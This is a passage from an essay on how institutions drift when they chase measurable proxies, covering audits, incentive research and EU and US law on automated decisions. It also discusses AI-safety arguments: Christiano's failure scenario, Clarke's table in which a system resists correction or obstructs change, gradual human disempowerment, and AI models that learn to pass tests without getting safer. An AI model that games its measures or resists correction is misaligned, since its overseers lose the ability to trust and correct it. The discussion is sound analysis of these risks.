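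Staff are often the first to know about a problem. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media 13% and the main financial regulator 7%. But most of the employees whose names became known said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to other duties. Drift is also harder to report than fraud. An accountant can show a journalist a false invoice, but a nurse who says colleagues talk less to lonely residents may have no evidence to offer.

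Professional pride can correct poor work even when no one complains. Jonathan Kolstad reported in *Information and Quality When Motivation is Intrinsic* (2013) that when Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgeons, the surgeons' response to learning how they compared with their peers was four times as large as their response to the effect on their income. But David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania also led surgeons and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, whose health suffered. Pride seems to help most when the measure matches what the profession already values and members cannot improve their scores by choosing easier cases.

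Voters mostly reward what they can see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 or so of later damage. A minister who worked to improve something that no published figure covers could expect similarly little credit from voters.

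Courts can stop an institution that breaks the law, even when most voters do not care. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, who had been charged a false debt under the Robodebt scheme, but by then it had been sending out letters by the thousand for more than three years. Someone charged a false debt has a legal right to assert, but nobody has a legal right to an unhurried conversation with a call-centre employee, so a court could not stop such conversations from disappearing.

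### Christiano's warning

In the first part of his 2019 essay, the AI safety researcher Christiano set out the strong version of the worry, that all these corrections will eventually fail. For example, a campaign can use trial and error to find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice. It cannot use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can measure soon and goals they cannot.

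He applies the same contrast to crime and well-being. Police can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and a government can raise people's reported satisfaction without helping them live good lives. At first the measure and the goal improve together. Later, the easiest way to improve the figures may be to hide police failures, discourage complaints and give people a false sense of security.

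Christiano thinks people would fix the proxies for a while, but that this would get harder as the systems became more complicated, until the fixes also depended on software optimized for something measurable. For example, a regulator might use AI to look for misleading complaint figures and then judge the AI by how many cases it closed. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer and might never agree on what had failed.

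Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome. He was describing a world in which developers fail to make AI that tries to do what people intend, and he wrote in the comments that he expected them to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also said that the stage he described might be brief. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that it would be unstable, because people with fairly reliable AI would use it to make better AI and to undo harms such as social-media feeds that manipulate users to get clicks. If he is right, people will be able to fix the proxies, but the owners may still be unwilling to. A company that profits from clicks may keep the feed even if it knows how to build a better one.

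### Do people notice and adapt?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people have previously had powerful tools for pursuing the wrong goal and noticed the bad results. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, and the computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the computer recommended 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate sensibly.

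Dantzig was well placed to notice a bad result because he was going to eat the food himself, and 500 gallons of vinegar is plainly absurd. The head office of a care-home company does not live with the results of its minute log, and no figure in the log is that absurd. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, imagined software that lowers reported crime by making the report form longer. He thought people would quickly catch on, and that the software would need many rounds of correction before it found a trick they missed. This is reassuring about the early rounds, but each correction removes only a trick people can see and leaves the hidden ones.

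Police records in England and Wales provide a test that partly supports the critics. In 2013 statisticians warned that recorded crime had been falling faster than a large household survey suggested. The survey asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. A police constable, James Patrick, told Parliament that officers were under-recording crime, and in 2014 inspectors estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them. The official statistics lost their quality mark. By 2024 the statistics regulator estimated that police recorded about 92% of reported crimes, up from about 80%. The correction worked, but it took roughly a decade and relied on a costly survey and a constable who spoke out.

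*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five obstacles that could permanently prevent such a correction. The last column of the table shows which ones apply even if AI is only a tool.

| Obstacle | Clarke's example | Does it need AI with its own goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who gives up the proxy falls behind | A police chief who drops a biased prediction tool may see reported crime rise and lose a promotion | No |
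| Those who profit lobby against change | Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 | No |
| People honestly disagree about whether things are going badly | The argument over whether capitalism is good in the long run | No |
| Society depends on the system and loses the skills to replace it | Medical schools close because AI does doctors' work | No |
| The system resists correction | It protects people better if they do not complain, or obstructs attempts to change it | Only for deliberate obstruction |

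Clarke thought that competition, lobbying and disagreement would delay a correction, and that dependence and resistance could make the delay permanent. If AI is only a tool, the case for permanence rests mainly on dependence. Clarke's best precedent is the spread of farming. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they outnumbered and displaced them. After some generations, the farmers could not have returned to hunting and gathering, because they had too many people to feed and had lost the necessary skills. Clarke called the historical evidence "far from decisive", and farming is only a loose parallel for an institution that pursues a meaningless score, because farming gave people food they could see and eat.

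Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, questioned Clarke's policing example, arguing that people might reasonably choose a biased algorithm over biased officers if it reduces crime at lower cost. Clarke accepted this but said each such choice could make the algorithm harder to remove later. Clarke had also argued that cheating would be harder to detect, because machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, whereas people can investigate a human institution, as eventually happened with CompStat. Shah replied that an AI system is easier to inspect than the person it replaces, and Clarke agreed that the danger is greater when software replaces a whole institution. An investigator can interview twenty officers separately and compare their stories, but has fewer places to look if one system did all their work.

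### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work and consent. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep taxpayers healthy and educated, while one funded by oil has less need to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and governments could collect revenue and keep order with much less cooperation from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's losses of economic, cultural and political influence would then reinforce one another until they could not be reversed.

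Most of this concerns labour and political power, and would apply even if every metric were perfect. In the narrower part about metrics, Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI can help them pursue those rewards more effectively. An institution can drift in this way even when every AI system does exactly what its users asked, as when software finds and removes a nurse's unrecorded half-hour of conversation.

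Both parts of the argument apply when software replaces staff who have discretion. The nurse provides the conversation, knows what it is worth and can object when it stops. A care home that replaces the nurse with a monitoring system loses both the care and someone who would notice that it was missing.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical essay, finds the disempowerment argument most convincing where AI does not serve its users' interests or where a small group of people ends up with most of the power. If AI did serve its users, people could still own capital, tax the income from AI and ask truthful advisers where current policies would lead. The heads of governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to prevent their own loss of control. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is weaker against lasting drift, because a few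 owners could stay in control of a care-home company without ever wanting to know whether the residents are lonely.

The same essay argues that a slow danger leaves time to respond, with help from powerful AI. One of the paper's authors replied to critics in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that even AI that faithfully represents each person might not solve problems that require everyone to act together. The author was unsure, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter. For instance, better-informed garage owners would still have lost customers by failing dirty cars, unless they could all agree to be strict.

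Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of this kind for including only the feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly before the technology has done the damage they fear. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, also relies on people keeping the power to vote and regulate. The history of No Child Left Behind partly supports this view, since American parents, teachers and politicians turned against the law and Congress replaced it after 13 years. But people need to know what they are losing before they fight for it, and that is hardest when the published figures are improving.

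### What would make the harm last?

If AI's own goals played no part, a metric would probably cause lasting harm only if three conditions held together. Competition would have to reward the metric, so that an institution that dropped it lost money or status. Few people would still have to know what the unmeasured good was like, and no evidence from outside the institution could reveal the failure.

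The evidence is strongest for competition. Rivals put pressure on garages, English hospitals in the 1990s and American law schools to pursue something other than their purpose. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, raises the possibility that this drift could spread because teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Competition can also push institutions back toward their purpose, as it did in English hospitals after 2006, and so can the cost of gaming a measure, as with the token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon.

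Some early evidence suggests that people lose skills when software helps them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors began to use AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The doctors were not assigned to AI at random, and other changes may explain part of the fall. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) predicts a more general but so far conjectural decline, in which institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow and costly, until people can no longer challenge automated decisions.

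A few people may be enough to keep neglected knowledge alive. By the mid-twentieth century, British hospitals had become much better at curing patients than at caring for those they could not cure. Cicely Saunders, who trained as a nurse and later as a doctor, learned at a small London home for the dying that painkillers worked better when given regularly than when given only after the pain returned. She opened St Christopher's Hospice in 1967, and its methods spread around the world. Metrics had not caused the neglect, but the recovery shows that a profession can relearn a practice most of its members have abandoned, if the practice survives somewhere.

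Outside signals have survived in most of the well-documented cases of drift, but this is partly because researchers need such a signal to document a case. If an institution lost something that nobody else measured or remembered, the loss would not appear in any study. Signals can also fade for ordinary reasons. In 2023, statisticians temporarily stopped publishing the main estimates from Britain's Labour Force Survey because too few people answered it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a more worrying possibility, in which people choose AI advisers that play down long-term losses and dismiss studies showing that those advisers are unreliable. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale, or that a metric has caused all three conditions in one institution.

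## Which safeguards keep a measure useful?

A safeguard has to suit the way a measure fails. Auditors can catch an ambulance service that alters its response times, but an audit of the call centre's marks would find nothing wrong if employees had stopped ringing customers back. Most safeguards also need evidence from outside the measure, which costs money even in years when it reveals no problem. The law helps only partly, because most of it concerns who makes the final decision rather than what an institution measures.

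### When the metric covers only part of the job

The cheapest way to discourage people from shifting effort away from unmeasured work is to attach little or no reward to the metric. In the Chinese clock factories, even a letter of encouragement achieved part of what the bonus did. But managers may ignore a metric that has no consequences, as the Welsh ambulance figures suggest. A company can also choose managers who care about the neglected work, though nobody has tested how well this protects that work.

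An institution may be able to keep a reward if it improves the measure the reward is based on. Two experiments offered teachers rewards of similar size, typically 2% to 4% of a year's pay. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that teachers held more exam-preparation sessions and scores rose, but the gains disappeared after the programme ended (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010). In India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman used tests that included conceptual questions, which are harder to answer by rote. Pupils improved on those questions too, and in science and social studies, for which teachers got no bonus (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2011). Schools in the two countries differed in many other ways, so the tests may explain only part of the contrast.

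An organisation can also treat a bad score as a reason to investigate instead of as a verdict. Even a crude figure can then be useful, because someone who visits the ward can notice what it leaves out. The regulator began investigating Stafford Hospital because of its high death rates, which the trust had blamed on the way it coded patients' records.

Using a metric to decide where to inspect works only if it directs inspectors to roughly the right places. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, used a statistical risk score to decide where to go first. Alex Griffiths and colleagues found in *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2017) that the score did not predict what inspectors found. Inspectors therefore also need to visit some places at random, partly to learn whether the metric works.

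Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by neglecting one duty. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, advised managers in *High Output Management* (1983) to pair each indicator with a second that would reveal the damage the first was likely to cause. For example, a manager who tracks stock levels should also track shortages. The energy company could pair its marks with the share of customers who have to call again within a week.

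But even a long list of measures leaves things out. In 2004 the British government began to pay family doctors according to 146 indicators. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Tim Doran and colleagues compared rewarded and unrewarded care. Rewarded care improved at first, but by the third year unrewarded care had fallen below its earlier trend. Long lists also take time to record, and managers who combine the indicators into one score can no longer see which duty is being done badly.

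### When people falsify the figures

Audits can deter false reporting. A clinic that cares only about money will report honestly if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it would gain by falsifying a record.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 500 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 |

Assume for now that a check always detects a false record. If each check costs 5, checking 2% of records costs an average of 0.10 per record. If software cuts the cost of a check to 0.05, the auditor can check every record for half as much, and the penalty needed to deter falsification falls from just over 500 to just over 10. A mild penalty does less harm to someone who made an honest mistake, and managers are more likely to impose it. Research on crime also suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment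 does, according to Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013).

Benjamin Olken tested audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. He had engineers dig samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads had really cost. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. But much of the money still disappeared, and audited villages gave more jobs to relatives of project officials. People had apparently switched some of their corruption to a form that auditors were less likely to punish.

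An auditor's incentives matter as much as the number of audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). When an energy company lets its software vendor certify the accuracy of the marks, the arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old one.

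Random checks alone can waste effort. When the same researchers arranged extra inspections of randomly chosen factories, average emissions did not fall significantly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) explains that inspectors using their own judgement were already visiting the worst polluters. A sensible auditor might use most visits to follow up suspicions and keep a smaller random sample, so that anyone could be inspected and the auditor can estimate how much the targeted visits miss.

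The evidence for surprise inspections is mixed. American nursing homes improved around inspections and then relapsed, which suggests that surprise should help. But *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, found that unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting problems. Surprise probably matters most for things staff can change in a week, such as how many nurses are on the ward.

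### When people learn what the test rewards

An organisation can make coaching people to score well less useful by keeping some criteria secret or changing them. In theory, people who do not know which duty will count have a reason to attend to all of them. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer show in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018) that this can work better than open rules, but it also exposes people to risk. Employees also cannot learn from marks they do not understand or effectively challenge a mistake, and secrecy may break laws that entitle them to know how software judges them.

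A compromise is to publish every criterion but choose at random which ones to mark. Suppose the energy company publishes 20 duties and marks four of them each month. An employee who neglects one duty has a 20% chance of being marked on it in any month, and a 93% chance at least once in a year. Language models make this practical because applying a different rubric every month costs little. But employees' marks would be harder to compare from month to month, and a duty that nobody knows how to mark could never be on the list.

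### When a target has gone too far

Sometimes the measure is acceptable but the target is too high, as with the quota of 200 AI queries. Gong and colleagues suggest that lowering a target can show which activity the pressure was sustaining, because that activity stops. A firm could lower a target in a few branches first and see what is lost. But if the firm revises targets often, staff who expect good results to raise next year's target have a reason to hold back now.

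Neth examines two broader remedies. The first is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a version of this reaches the best possible result under their assumptions. At each step, the organisation works out how much good a little extra spending on each attribute would do. It then moves resources from the attribute where spending does the least good to the one where it does the most, and holds the others constant. In the earlier care-home example, a home with 4 units of safety and 2 of companionship can buy four times as much companionship as safety with the same small sum, so it should stop concentrating on safety.

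Neth points out that the home would have to measure every attribute and its effect on the true value. If it could do that, it would hardly need a proxy. A set of proxies is more realistic, but it can still leave out something that nobody can measure.

Neth's second remedy is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. This requires less knowledge, because managers need to know only whether life in the home is improving or declining, not by how much. The home that started with 3 units of each good would have ended close to the best possible total if it had stopped before sacrificing companionship. But if managers noticed the decline only after companionship had fallen by one unit, the home would already have lost the whole gain. They could not detect the decline from the safety score, which would have risen throughout.

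Both remedies therefore depend on independent evidence of how things are going. This could come from an anonymous survey of residents that affects nobody's pay, or from visits by experienced nurses who have not seen the scores. Neth warns that the damage may appear late and that something unrelated, such as a flu outbreak, may cause a decline. Leaving a few homes without the target would help managers tell whether the target was the cause. Neth also notes that an organisation may keep pursuing a failing proxy for legal or institutional reasons, and better information would not solve that.

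### Can AI do the auditing?

AI can read every record, but it may not recognise the false ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are false, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the genuine ones. It will flag 278 records, of which 198, or 71%, are genuine. Somebody should therefore investigate flagged records before imposing even a mild penalty on the clinic.

Blind spots are worse than random misses. If staff discover a kind of false record that the software never detects, they have no chance of being caught, so no penalty will deter them. A random human check of 2% of records would restore some deterrence, though the penalty would again have to exceed 500.

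Using a second AI model to check the first may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got an answer wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. People share blind spots too, but an experienced nurse's errors are less likely to match those of a model that reads only transcripts.

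An automated auditor also needs a target, and that target can be poorly chosen. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the American tax authority audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not use race to select them (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2023). Their simulations suggest that this can happen when the authority concentrates on wrongly claimed tax credits. Focusing on the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have produced the same disparity.

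Someone therefore has to check that the safeguards still work. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and co-authors, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) proposes oversight that can detect when its own instruments are failing. The article is mainly about testing AI models, which can learn to do well on a test without becoming safer or more useful, but much of the advice applies to other measures. Its warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale, shrinking differences between the best performers, and gains that do not appear in real outcomes. If nearly every employee at the call centre averaged 98 while complaints rose, managers would have reason to distrust the marks.

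Gasser and co-authors recommend regular independent reviews, evaluators with different incentives, and a sunset clause under which a measure expires unless somebody shows that it still works. The sunset clause helps because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the measure. But replacing measures often would interrupt the long records that reveal a slow decline. The article also treats the decay of measures under pressure as inevitable, but Campbell's example of the cost-of-living index suggests that this is too strong.

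### What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under official guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if somebody just routinely approves the computer's output.

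In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to some scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's credit scores, while banks decided whether to lend. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The same reasoning might cover a usage score or risk score that managers almost always follow.

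The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber, which has appealed, says it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions were usually brief, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The violations concerned automation and a lack of information, so Uber could still judge drivers by customer ratings if a person properly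 reviewed the decisions.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. A later draft by the member states appeared to drop the proposed restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights network. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026, but that Parliament must settle its own before they can negotiate a final text.

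The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who work through apps. Only a human may suspend or dismiss them, and companies must tell them how automated systems judge their performance and consult their representatives before changing those systems. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe these rules in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* and cite a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said an algorithm had cut them off at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing, which suggests that human review would have many errors to correct.

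Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026). The Czech Republic expected its main provisions to take effect in January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law.

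Britain, by contrast, allows most automated decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 and sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for a human to intervene.

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California passed a warehouse quota law in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed with their own. California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules on automated decisions about workers, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027.

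| Law | What it requires of a human reviewer | Does it affect the choice of metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Authority to change the decision, and a chance for the person affected to state their case and contest it | Hardly; a non-binding passage calls for appropriate statistical methods |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decision on suspension or dismissal; overseers need training, power to override and protection from punishment for using it | Partly; it bans data on workers' emotional state and systems that put undue pressure on them |
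| UK Act | "Meaningful" involvement if the decision is to count as human; otherwise intervention on request | No |
| California's privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output, consideration of other information and authority to change the decision | Slightly; some exemptions require that the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |
| California's quota law | Nothing | It limits targets; a quota may not prevent breaks, toilet visits or compliance with safety law |

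Requiring that reviewers have real authority would have helped Robodebt's compliance officers, but it would not help a reviewer who has two minutes per case or whose manager counts how often they disagree with the software. None of these laws requires an employer to show that a metric measures good work in general, so a company could comply with most of them while a person carefully applied a bad measure.

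Laws against discrimination can sometimes apply to the metric itself. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system had unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even when they were ill or on strike, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount. California's quota law also uses an outside measure, the injury rate. If a warehouse's rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average, the state's labour commissioner must consider whether to investigate.

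The quota law has already led to a dispute over what counts as a quota. In 2024 the commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers partly against their colleagues. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of system, because workers cannot know how fast they must work if the standard depends on everyone else's speed.
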